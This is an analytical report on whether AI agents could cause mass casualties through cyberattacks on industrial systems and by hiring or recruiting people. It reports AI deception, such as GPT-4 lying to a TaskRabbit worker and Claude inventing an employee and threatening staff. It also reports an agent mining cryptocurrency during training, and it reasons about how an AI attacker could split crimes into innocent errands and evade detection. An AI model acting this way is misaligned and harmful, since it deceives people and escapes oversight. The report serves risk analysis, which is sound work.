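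AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a research company's office network. It contains no industrial equipment, but attackers often have to get through an office network to reach the machines behind it. The range has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

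Models are also getting better at cyber tasks quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks they could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase each year, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. However, these tasks measure skill at breaking into computers, not knowledge of pumps or furnaces.

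Attackers are also using AI against real industrial equipment. On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against the small computers that control pumps and other machinery. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the advisory as calling this "an active threat". The advisory describes reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, but does not show that AI-written code changed how any machinery ran. *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры* ("AI has reached critical infrastructure") (Antipov, 2026) reports that in November Switzerland officially acknowledged for the first time that break-ins involving AI had reached its critical infrastructure, though without serious disruption. On the public evidence, AI has so far made human attackers of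 industrial systems faster, but nobody has documented an AI attacker taking over such a system outside a laboratory and hurting people with it.

### Which protections better hacking wears down

The protection AI probably weakens most is attackers' unfamiliarity with the equipment. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that hackers used to have to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could attack it. An AI can read the manuals in minutes, and the agents in Booz Allen's laboratory coped with systems they had not seen before. Cost also matters, because if breaking into a network takes a skilled team several months, only a few targets are worth attacking. The median Zero Energy run cost $168, so a thousand attempts at that price would cost $168,000. This is only a rough guide, because real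 networks are messier than the range and some have people watching them.

Knowledge of the physical process is harder to get from documents. An AI may know how chlorine dosing works in general, but not that one pump at a particular site sticks, or that the operator there ignores a certain alarm. Like the rocket designers in Lee's example, it would need a physical test to be sure, but it cannot rehearse on the target without risking discovery. It could learn some of these details by watching the plant's data for months, since, as the co-founder of Frenos puts it, AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". But a failed attempt may disrupt the plant and alert the staff, so the AI would still need to succeed the first time.

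Better hacking could defeat digital safety systems that share a network with the rest of the plant, and Triton suggests that human hackers were already close to this in 2017. But hacking can't change how a spring-loaded valve works or how much poison is in a tank. Utilities could also still run their plants by hand if they employ people who know how. A region with enough staff to do this at five waterworks may not have enough for fifty, though, and an executive at the security company Horizon3.ai, whom Zorz quotes on the British case, warns that the next attack could hit several small operators at once.

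Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, because industrial operators often cannot switch equipment off to update it, and many are short of money and staff. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences do not keep up.

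A simple formula helps to show how much all this matters for casualties. If an attacker tries *n* separate sites, succeeds at a share *q* of them, and kills *d* people on average at each success, the expected number of deaths is

*D* = *n* × *q* × *d*.

Better hacking mainly raises the number of sites attacked (*n*) and the share of attacks that succeed (*q*). The number of deaths per success (*d*) depends much more on what is at the site, how close people live and how quickly operators respond. To take invented figures, if an AI attacked 500 waterworks, succeeded at 80% of them and killed one person for every 20 successes, 20 people would die. To kill 1,000 people with the same 400 successes, it would have to kill an average of 2.5 people per success, which is 50 times as many. This is some reason to expect that AI will make attacks on industry much more common before it makes them much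 more deadly.

However, the formula assumes that the sites are independent, and the parts of a power grid are not. Losing many power stations at once can black out a region where losing them one at a time would have had little effect.

### How many people would a long blackout kill?

Blackouts kill people through heat, cold, failed medical equipment and generator fumes. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout with the number expected in normal conditions and found about 90 extra deaths, although most of the city had power again within about a day.

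*Business Blackout*, a 2015 scenario published by the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a much larger outage caused by hackers. Malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power, some of them for weeks. The scenario predicts that more people would die as health and safety systems failed, but its main figures are for the economic cost. New York's 90 deaths in a city of about eight million, or roughly 11 per million, allow a crude estimate of the death toll. The same rate among 93 million people gives about 1,000 deaths, which would just reach the threshold for mass-casualty harm. This estimate assumes summer weather and New York's death rate everywhere, and it ignores the extra deaths that would come from an outage lasting weeks.

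Past disasters suggest that the death toll from a blackout depends heavily on its season and duration. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when more than four million homes and businesses lost power, and BuzzFeed News used excess deaths to estimate the true figure at around 700. The cold would have killed some of these people even without the blackout. In Puerto Rico, where some areas had no power for months after Hurricane Maria in 2017, researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about six months, in a population of just over three million. But the hurricane also wrecked roads, homes and water supplies, so the blackout accounts for only part of that toll.

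People also cite far higher numbers. The best known is that 90% of Americans would die if the national grid failed for a year. It goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman took the figure from a novel and the chairman of a government commission on electromagnetic attack agreed that it was in the right range. The figure assumes that almost nobody restores the grid or brings in food and fuel from outside during that year, and it is not based on a published model of who would die and when.

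A wide blackout is probably the most plausible way for an AI attacker to kill 1,000 people without any human helper, but no hacker has come close to causing one. The Lloyd's scenario affects more than a hundred times as many people as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, and it depends on breaking generators, which take far longer to replace than a tripped switch does to reset. In Ukraine, most of the equipment was still usable, and crews restored power within hours.

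## Can AI systems hire people to act for them?

The best-known case of an AI system hiring a person comes from a test of GPT-4 in early 2023, before OpenAI released the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, was checking whether GPT-4 could gather resources by itself. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

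GPT-4 came up with the lie, but a researcher operated the web browser for it and gave it hints. The centre concluded that the early versions it tested were poor at acquiring resources on their own. Agents can now operate a browser themselves, and at least one company has built a marketplace with them in mind.

### How an agent hires someone

A task marketplace is an online platform where a client posts a job and a stranger does it for pay. An agent can use ordinary ones such as Fiverr and Upwork if, as Krook notes, its user gives it a payment card or a login. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, also lets software place orders directly. A hire there goes roughly like this:

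1. The agent's owner connects it to the site. The connection can use an API, a channel through which programs send commands to a website, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give AI models access to outside tools.
2. The agent posts a job with a place, a price and the proof it wants back, such as a photograph.
3. It picks a worker. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, it can search people by location and hourly rate and contact them, or it can wait for people to apply.
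4. The payment goes into escrow, which means that the platform holds the money until the client approves the work.
5. The worker sends the proof. The client checks it and releases the money.

People can stay involved at any of these steps. Clients can choose a worker themselves or let their agent do it, according to RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* ("AI had been threatening for years to take our jobs"), notes that a person can also supervise and approve payments, according to the platform's documentation.

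Checking the work is probably the hardest step for an agent. A photograph can mislead, so the agent may ask for location data or a video, or pay a second person to inspect the work. Each of these checks adds cost and can also go wrong.

Workers have reasons to distrust clients too. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, reports that one of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings in the paper's data that clients had marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. Some of those clients may have got the work done without paying, and others may have closed a listing they no longer needed.

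### What people and agents post on RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site's first jobs appeared. Clients had posted 99 of them, about a third, through the API or MCP instead of the website. The median pay was $25 per worker.

A listing posted through a programmatic channel may not come from an AI acting alone, because a person can write a short script that posts jobs. Some of the 99 do look automated. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Another system asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address that only a program on the client's own computer could read. Some of the other 204 listings may also be automated, since an agent using the website through a browser looks like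 a person.

The two researchers judged 51 listings to be abusive and described six classes of abuse:

- creating accounts for other people to use
- impersonating someone, for example in job interviews
- gathering information about places or people
- faking popularity on social media
- getting round login checks
- signing up to financial services to collect referral bonuses

The paper's counts for these classes add up to only 35, and the researchers don't explain the difference. They also used a broad definition, counting as reconnaissance both the calls about library hours and a request to bring a cold soft drink to a man at a club in Barcelona. A more worrying job asked someone to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them in person. Abuse of this kind is older than AI agents. The paper cites earlier research that classed about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace,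 as abusive.

Other figures in the paper also conflict. It reports that 14 jobs, or 8.3% of the total, required someone to be at a particular location, but 14 is 4.6% of 303, and 8.3% would be 25. The listings had 12,049 openings in total, mostly because a single social media job could have hundreds. The paper reports 295 filled openings in one passage and a fill rate of 0.8%, which would be about 96 openings, in another. On either count, clients filled fewer than 3% of the openings.

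The low fill rate does not seem to come from a lack of willing workers, because the median listing drew 29 applications. In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, though many of these people may never have looked for a job there. On startup investor Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, founder Alexander Liteplo claims that the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue, or about four cents per user, within two weeks of launch.

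A larger count from the autumn suggests that most clients are still people. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in El País, reports on an analysis by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, of 779 listings. On the site, 676 of them (87%) were labelled as coming from humans, 72 from AI agents or bots, and 31 from "other". Liteplo told the newspaper that most listings came from "humans who run or use agents". Only about half of the jobs required a human body.

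The two studies measured automated hiring differently, so their figures of 33% and 9% don't show that it fell. Mehta and Deshkumar looked at the technical channel through which each listing arrived, while YeckehZaare used the site's labels, which nobody outside the company can verify. In the February data, all 99 programmatic listings were labelled "human". If the site still labels listings this way, the true share from agents could be well above 9%. Neither study shows how many of the clients were agents that had come up with the job themselves.

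Individual cases are just as hard to interpret, because a person often turns out to be behind them. In October somebody was paid $70 to stand in central Budapest for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, but Pérez Colomé explains that a Hungarian artist had arranged it. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that a bot called Klawfman commissioned a diver to release a lobster into the sea in March. The bot's handlers were involved throughout, and the diver complained that he had not been paid the $270.

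The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how a WIRED reporter offered himself for hire on the site for as little as $5 an hour. No agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs. For one of them, an apparent AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic's offices. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours. The delivery was a publicity stunt by a person promoting a startup. The reporter had earned nothing after two days.

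One client offered €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, but somebody did it. An AI attacker might therefore not need a convincing cover story for a small, odd and apparently harmless errand.

### Shops and a party

Managing people over weeks is harder than hiring someone for a single errand, and several groups have let AI agents try it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup behind the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, first tried a much smaller shop in Anthropic's office in the spring of 2025. A version of Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs' staff to fill the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money. Claude told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and discussed restocking with an Andon Labs employee it had invented. When a real employee pointed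 this out, Claude threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. It also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models and better tools had made the agent's business much steadier. But after hearing about thefts, the agent tried to recruit a member of staff as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

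Luna's shop, which opened in 2026, went much further and is good evidence that people will take a regular job with an AI manager. However, Andon Labs legally employs the workers, so they can complain to a real company if they are not paid. An AI attacker without a human sponsor would find that arrangement hard to copy.

AI Village, a project in which several agents work together in public on open-ended goals, has tested whether agents can get help for free. In 2025 its organisers asked four agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents wasted hours looking for a contact list that one of them had made up. Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco, where a human volunteer ran the evening. The guests knew AI agents had organised the event, and many probably came out of curiosity about that. Their curiosity would not help an attacker who had to stay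 hidden, and it may fade as such events become common.

These trials are better evidence of how people respond to AI agents than of the limits of current agents, because the models of 2025 made mistakes that newer ones make less often. But the workers and guests in each trial had the same reasons to trust the arrangement: a known organisation stood behind it, the work was legal, and nobody had to do anything they would want to hide.

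### Money and identity

To pay a worker, an agent needs money, a way to send it, and usually a legal identity that satisfies whoever handles the payment. A user can supply all of these by sharing a card. Banks and card companies are making this easier. Visa and Mastercard both announced services in 2025 that let an agent pay with a credential tied to its user's card, and Google published a payment standard in which the user digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy. These systems let a user set limits, and they leave records that can be traced to that user. They restrain a misaligned agent more than they restrain a malicious user, who can set the limits as high as the card allows.

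An agent without a cooperative user could pay people in cryptocurrency. A program can create a wallet by generating a secret number, with no identity check. RentAHuman's worker profiles include wallet addresses, and Built In reports that the site pays its workers in cryptocurrency. The agent would still need to get some coins. It might earn or steal them, or mine them, as the Alibaba agent started doing during training. It might also receive them as a gift. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to support a chatbot called Truth Terminal, although a person looked after the wallet.

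Most cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a public ledger that investigators can search, and in most large economies the exchanges that turn coins into ordinary money must check their customers' identity. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked coins can also freeze them. This makes it risky to move large sums, but payments of $25, the median price of an errand, would attract little attention, and $1,000 would buy forty errands.

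Task marketplaces mostly run identity checks on workers rather than clients. TaskRabbit, for example, runs background checks on the people who come to a client's home, while the client mainly needs a working payment card. On RentAHuman, clients can look for a verification badge on a worker's profile, but the workers in the February data had no reliable way to tell whether a client was a person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an agent also has no legal identity, so it is unclear who has contracted with the worker and who owes the money.

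If a platform does check its clients, an attacker can try to hire someone who will pass the check. Eight of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as abusive asked workers to open accounts for someone else. One offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. This suggests that a willing stranger's identity may be cheap, although an application does not mean that anyone delivered an account. Some workers may not know that they are lending their identity. Real Estate News (2026) reports a property firm's warning that fraudsters abroad hire American gig workers to post fake rental adverts, because a foreign poster would raise suspicion.

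Platforms can also screen the jobs themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect signs of abuse, such as requests to create accounts or move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, including all 51 that the researchers had judged abusive and one harmless one. This overstates how well the rules work, since the researchers wrote them after labelling the same listings, but it does show how crude the abuse was. One client openly asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords, and the listing stayed up.

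A more careful attacker could avoid all seven rules by rewording its requests. Better software could catch the rewording, but software that checks each job separately will miss a harmful plan made up of harmless jobs. A platform would have a better chance of catching the plan if it reviewed everything one client had ordered, but the attacker could then use several accounts or platforms. In that case, the most useful check may come from the company that runs the AI model. It can see the whole plan if the agent writes it down and the attacker is using the company's service, not a model running on the attacker's own computers.

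### Who is guilty when software gives the orders?

Criminal law normally deters people from helping with an attack, but it is less effective when they do not know what they are part of. Krook analyses this mainly under English law, where the "innocent agent" principle treats an unwitting helper almost as a tool of whoever is using them, as in the poisoned apple case.

An AI agent could turn its workers into innocent agents, people who unknowingly help commit a crime, by splitting the crime into separate errands. Krook imagines a bank robbery in which one worker rents a van and another drives it somewhere. Each errand is legal, and a court could convict these workers of helping only if they knew the essential facts of the crime. A worker who suspected something and chose not to ask might still be guilty, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

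If a human planner uses innocent people to carry out a crime, the law can still punish the planner. If the planner is software, there may be no one to hold criminally responsible, because software has no legal personality and cannot form criminal intent. Krook calls this a responsibility gap and considers whether the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired worker would each be liable in five scenarios. Only one of the 20 outcomes makes someone clearly liable, where a user deliberately directs an agent to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected. In the other nine, the party is not liable.

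The count makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which by definition escapes punishment in every scenario, and a crime goes unpunished only if all four parties escape. For that to happen, the user must have had no criminal purpose or be impossible to find, the developer must not have been negligent, and the workers must have known nothing about the crime. A misaligned agent that hires strangers for innocent-looking errands could meet all these conditions. A terrorist who gave the same agent its orders would be guilty under ordinary criminal law, though the police would still have to find them.

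Krook rejects punishing the agent, since a user could open a new account and start again, and prefers to put more responsibility on people. Users and workers would be liable for commonly known risks even without bad intent, and deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards to commit harm would become an offence. Krook also suggests a rule like the one in Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the harm it does. This would encourage users to supervise their agents, but Krook concedes that it would help little if the agent had never behaved dangerously before. Workers might also owe a duty of care, so that someone who accepted an obviously suspicious job from an agent could no longer plead ignorance.

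These changes could give the people and companies around an AI stronger reasons to check what it is doing, though they would not deter the AI itself. For preventing attacks, those checks matter more than whether a court can convict someone afterwards. Krook's four parties do not include the marketplace, although it is the only business that sees both the client's orders and the workers who carry them out.

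### From errands to harmful work

An agent with a few hundred dollars and a working account can already get many simple, lawful things done in the physical world. It can have someone take a photograph, collect a parcel, hold a sign or check whether a shop is open. The work is unreliable, but an agent can make up for that by hiring more people. Suppose that each worker does the job properly with probability *r*, independently of the others. If the agent gives the same job to *m* workers, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

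1 − (1 − *r*)*ᵐ*.

With *r* at one half, five workers give a 97% chance of success, and at the median price they cost $125.

Hiring spare workers is much riskier when the job is suspicious. If each of *m* workers has a probability *t* of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *t*)*ᵐ*. With five workers and an invented *t* of 10%, that chance is 59%. An attacker will therefore find it hard to get both reliability and secrecy unless the job looks so ordinary that *t* is close to zero. Some jobs cannot be made to look ordinary. A worker can photograph a building without wondering why, but someone who releases something dangerous in a crowd may well notice what they are handling.

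The studies of RentAHuman contain little about that kind of work. None of the six classes of abuse involves weapons or violence. This is only slightly reassuring, because the February data left out hidden or deleted listings, and an errand that formed part of an attack might look like any other. For example, anyone who took the San Francisco job could not have known whether the client was a lawyer with papers to serve or a stalker.

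The median of $25 that clients offer is for tasks that carry almost no risk and need almost no skill, so it also doesn't show what a person would want for knowingly taking part in a killing, or whether any sum would be enough. No public study has tested this with an AI as the client, and it would be hard to do so ethically. The closest evidence comes from human criminals and intelligence services, who have been recruiting strangers online for years.

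## Do strangers recruited online carry out harmful acts?

An intelligence officer who recruits a stranger through a messaging app faces many of the same limits as an AI agent would. The officer can send words and money, but cannot meet the recruit or watch the job. Russia has often recruited this way since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, after which European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working in Europe under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports an estimate by the risk firm Dragonfly that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents themselves before 2022 and less than 10% since 2024. Criminals and people hired online have taken over much of the work.

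### Russia's hired saboteurs

Counts of these attacks vary widely, mainly because researchers count different kinds of incident. Dragonfly had recorded more than 800 incidents potentially linked to Russia by August 2026, but many were cyberattacks or stray military drones, which don't require recruits. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarises a narrower count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). In the year to September 2026, arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents involving explosives from 4 to 11. The article's percentages imply about 90 incidents in all.

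The best data on the recruits come from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people who took part. Around 95% of these people had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, 44 had a criminal record, and 11 were under 18. Few fit the news reports' image of a lone "disposable agent", since about 90% worked with at least one other person.

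*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on a workshop whose participants had posed as recruits on the messaging app Telegram. The recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or some basic personal details, did not check them, and then sent a list of jobs to choose from. Handlers often start with an easy task for very little money and move on to arson or explosives later. The table shows some of the sums involved.

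| Job | Money offered or paid | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars offered | RUSI |
| Filming vandalism against a British mosque | £100 offered | ICCT |
| Installing a camera | $400 offered | RUSI |
| Reconnaissance in Poland | About $600 paid in bitcoin | RUSI |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 offered | ICCT |
| Setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius | €10,000 promised, a used car given | RUSI |
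| Murder | Up to $10,000 offered | RUSI |

Like the teenager who burned the IKEA store, other saboteurs received less than they were promised, and some received nothing. Handlers can keep doing this because new recruits rarely hear from earlier ones. For small jobs, a handler does not seem to need a good reputation or even a known identity. Many of the young recruits did not know who the real client was.

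People recruited for low pay do unreliable work. In September 2024, a network run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine's army. An intermediary in Spain helped to organise the attacks, and the second pair of arsonists travelled from Spain but failed to start a fire. The network also sent a Cuban man to assess the damage. A remote AI could likewise pay someone to do this.

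These attacks have killed very few people. The IISS reported in 2025 that the sabotage had caused no mass civilian casualties, according to Odessa Journal. In November 2026 Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer told Cole that signs of lethal intent were growing, but still said a death would be a significant escalation.

Luck may partly explain this record. In the summer of 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania ignited at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service said the Leipzig parcel would have brought down an aircraft if it had gone off in flight. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that the parcels may have been trial runs for attacks on cargo flights to North America, and that Lithuania and Poland later charged at least 20 people. In November 2025, three Ukrainians working for Russia blew up a railway track in Poland, and a train narrowly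 missed the damaged section.

Russia also has reasons to limit killing in NATO countries, where it wants to frighten governments out of helping Ukraine but doesn't want to start a war. It has been less careful inside Ukraine. According to Ukraine's security service, the BBC reported in 2025, Russia had recruited more than 800 Ukrainians over two years, including 240 minors. In March that year, a bomb killed a 17-year-old who was carrying it in Ivano-Frankivsk and badly injured his 15-year-old friend. The security service said their Russian handlers had detonated it remotely.

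The share of saboteurs the police catch is hard to estimate. Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states between January 2022 and August 2026, and 69 for 210 in Germany, France and Britain combined. These ratios do not show how many cases the police solved, because one attack can lead to several arrests. A British court, for example, sentenced five men over one warehouse fire in London. ICCT's figures probably overstate detection, since many plots become public only after an investigation succeeds. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified anyone. Some of those attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia. ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025), which explains a public dataset of such events, warns that the dataset's "suspected Russian activity" tag does not mean an event has been attributed to Russia.

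Authorities stop some attacks in advance. An earlier version of the ICCT data, which the German broadcaster DW reported, listed 110 plots up to July 2025, 21 of which had been foiled. The researchers thought the true number of foiled plots was significantly higher, because intelligence services keep some secret.

Arresting recruits does little to deter a handler who is safe in Russia and considers them expendable. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a dance instructor in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people across four EU countries in 2024. The threat of prison would not deter an AI handler either, though the AI could lose its accounts and the computers it runs on.

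### Teenagers hired to shoot people

Criminal gangs have gone further than Russia's recruiters by regularly hiring strangers to kill. Europol, the EU's police agency, calls this "violence as a service". OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025) reports that gangs offer children as young as 13 up to €20,000 for shootings, bombings and arson, and contact many of them through Snapchat, Telegram and WhatsApp. A criminologist quoted by Business Report (2024) says the parties to a contract killing in Sweden communicate only online, although some gangs also recruit children in their own neighbourhoods.

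Swedish figures suggest that strangers recruited online commonly carry out harmful acts, and that the problem is growing. The European Conservative's *Shootings Are Down in Sweden* (2025) cites police data in which 158 children under 15 were suspected of involvement in murder plots in the first eleven months of 2025, compared with 36 in 2023. Sweden's national police chief gave a lower figure of 127 up to November 2025 in a speech, *Folk och Försvar rikspolischef Petra Lundhs anförande* (Lundh, 2026), but this is still more than three times the 2023 number. The children suspected did not necessarily kill anyone, and strangers did not necessarily recruit them online.

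Politiet's *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025), a notice from the Norwegian police, explains that recruits get money, status or a sense of belonging, while the networks use young people to lower their own risk. A 13-year-old is easier to persuade to shoot someone than most adults are, but is also more likely to fail. ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) reports that a hired teenager shot dead Rio, a 16-year-old, as he left a Stockholm gym with friends in March 2025. Detectives told Rio's mother that he had been in the wrong place. Other recruits never reach their target. B.T.'s *Svensker kan blive den yngste dømte for drabsforsøg på bestilling* (2026) covers the Danish trial of a Swedish boy who was 15 when police arrested him near Copenhagen, before he could carry out what prosecutors say was a planned contract killing.

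In 2025 Europol set up a task force of 11 countries to fight the trade in violence for hire. By June 2026 the task force had made nearly 300 arrests and linked more than 1,500 people to the trade. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* breaks down the first 193 arrests into 63 perpetrators, 84 recruiters, 40 enablers and 6 instigators. Two-thirds of those arrested worked behind the scenes. The true proportion is probably lower, because the task force went looking for organisers, but a shooting clearly takes more than recruiting a willing teenager online. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) describes organisers training recruits to kill and supplying them with weapons. Someone has to get the gun to the shooter, and in a gang that person usually knows how it will be used.

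### Hitmen who did not exist

Clients with money but no criminal contacts have tried to hire killers on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their location. Several sites there have offered murder for hire. The best known, Besa Mafia, was a fraud with no killers. It took customers' bitcoin, invented reasons for delay and asked for more. In 2016 Stephen Allwine, a man in Minnesota, paid the site thousands of dollars to have his wife killed. Nobody came, and he eventually murdered her himself. The security researcher Chris Monteiro later got into the messages of Besa Mafia and its successors, which had no killers either. He and the journalist Carl Miller passed details of 175 intended victims to the police.

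The fraud works because a cheated customer cannot complain to the police or frighten the seller. An AI attacker would be in the same position. It could protect itself by paying in stages and starting with small jobs, as Russian handlers do, but this takes time and gives each recruit more chances to tell someone.

At least one dark-web murder contract appears to have been genuine. Russian investigators concluded that a drug dealer ordered the murder of Yevgenia Shishkina, a police investigator shot near Moscow in 2018, through a dark-web market. They arrested a 19-year-old medical student as the gunman and a 17-year-old as the go-between. The dealer was already established in that market, an advantage an unknown AI would lack.

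### People who did not know what they were doing

Deception can get people to do things they would not do for money. In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show. Men posing as producers had already paid them to play similar tricks on strangers. Prosecutors did not believe them, pointing out that both women had hurried to wash their hands. In 2019 Malaysia dropped the murder charge against Aisyah and let Huong plead guilty to a lesser offence, so the courts never settled what the women knew.

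If the two women were telling the truth, they carried out an assassination with a chemical weapon without knowing it. But they could do so only because others knew the plan. Prosecutors accused four North Korean men, who flew out of Malaysia the same day, of directing the attack. The recruiters met the women in person and rehearsed the pranks with them, and somebody had to make the poison and bring it to the airport. An AI might write the cover story and pay for the rehearsals, but that would not supply the nerve agent.

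Ukraine's supporters have used a similar method in Russia with much less personal contact. In April 2023 Darya Trepova gave a statuette to the pro-war blogger Vladlen Tatarsky at a café in St Petersburg. A bomb inside it killed him and injured dozens of people. Trepova told the court that she had believed the statuette held a listening device, and that she had taken instructions over Telegram from a man she knew as Gestalt. The court sentenced her to 27 years in prison. If her account is accurate, a handler she had never met persuaded her to deliver a bomb by making the job seem much less serious, though not innocent. As in Kuala Lumpur, though, somebody else had built the weapon.

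The largest known operation of this kind took place on 1 June 2025, when Ukrainian drones flew out of lorries parked near Russian air bases. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. The lorry drivers reportedly believed they were delivering wooden cabins and were told by phone where to stop. Driving a lorry is ordinary work, so they had little reason to look inside the load.

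A few unwitting drivers did an essential part of the job, but President Zelensky said that the attack took a year and a half to prepare and that each drone had its own operator. That means more than a hundred people knew at least part of the plan, in addition to the agents who prepared the drones inside Russia and left before the attack. In all three cases, unwitting people moved or released the weapon, while people who knew the purpose obtained or made it. Deception therefore seems least useful for skilled work on something recognisably dangerous.

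### What would change with an AI handler?

An AI could hold far more conversations than a human recruiter, at any hour and in any common language. This would help most when very few people are willing. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to a harmful job. A human who can approach 50 people a day would expect one recruit every 200 days, while an AI that can approach 10,000 a day would expect one every day. Recruiting in many languages could also help an attacker avoid detection. RUSI notes that investigators who cover only a few languages are slower to notice recruitment channels.

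But contacting more people also creates more witnesses. If an AI approaches *N* people, a share *a* agrees and a share *t* reports it, it can expect *Na* recruits and *Nt* reports. The number of reports for each recruit is

*Nt* / *Na* = *t* / *a*,

which does not fall as *N* grows. With *a* at one in 10,000 and an invented *t* of one in 100, each recruit comes with 100 reports. Most might lead nowhere, but together they could reveal a pattern or get the accounts closed. To improve the ratio, the AI would have to choose better targets or conceal its purpose for longer. Patience would help with both, since an AI can spend weeks on friendly conversation with someone who may turn out to be useless.

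Saving the handler's time would matter less for the attacks themselves. Many recruits already work for a few hundred euros, which Russia can afford. A cheap handler makes more difference to a small group or a lone person, who could run a campaign that once needed an intelligence service or a gang. Such a campaign would probably consist mostly of graffiti, surveillance and arson. A fire in an occupied building could kill dozens of people, but that is far below the threshold for mass-casualty harm.

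State backing becomes more important as the attacks get more ambitious. The GRU can supply explosives and people who know how to use them. In several cases, people wanted for crimes in Russia disappeared from the country's wanted lists and later turned up in Europe as saboteurs, so Russia may also be able to offer freedom from prosecution. Some of its recruitment that looks remote relies on personal ties. Ukrainian refugees often heard from someone they had known before the war, friends drew in young recruits, and a group of Serbians who vandalised Jewish and Muslim sites in France had reportedly trained together in Serbia. An AI could imitate an old friend in messages, but it could not train anyone in person or erase a criminal record.

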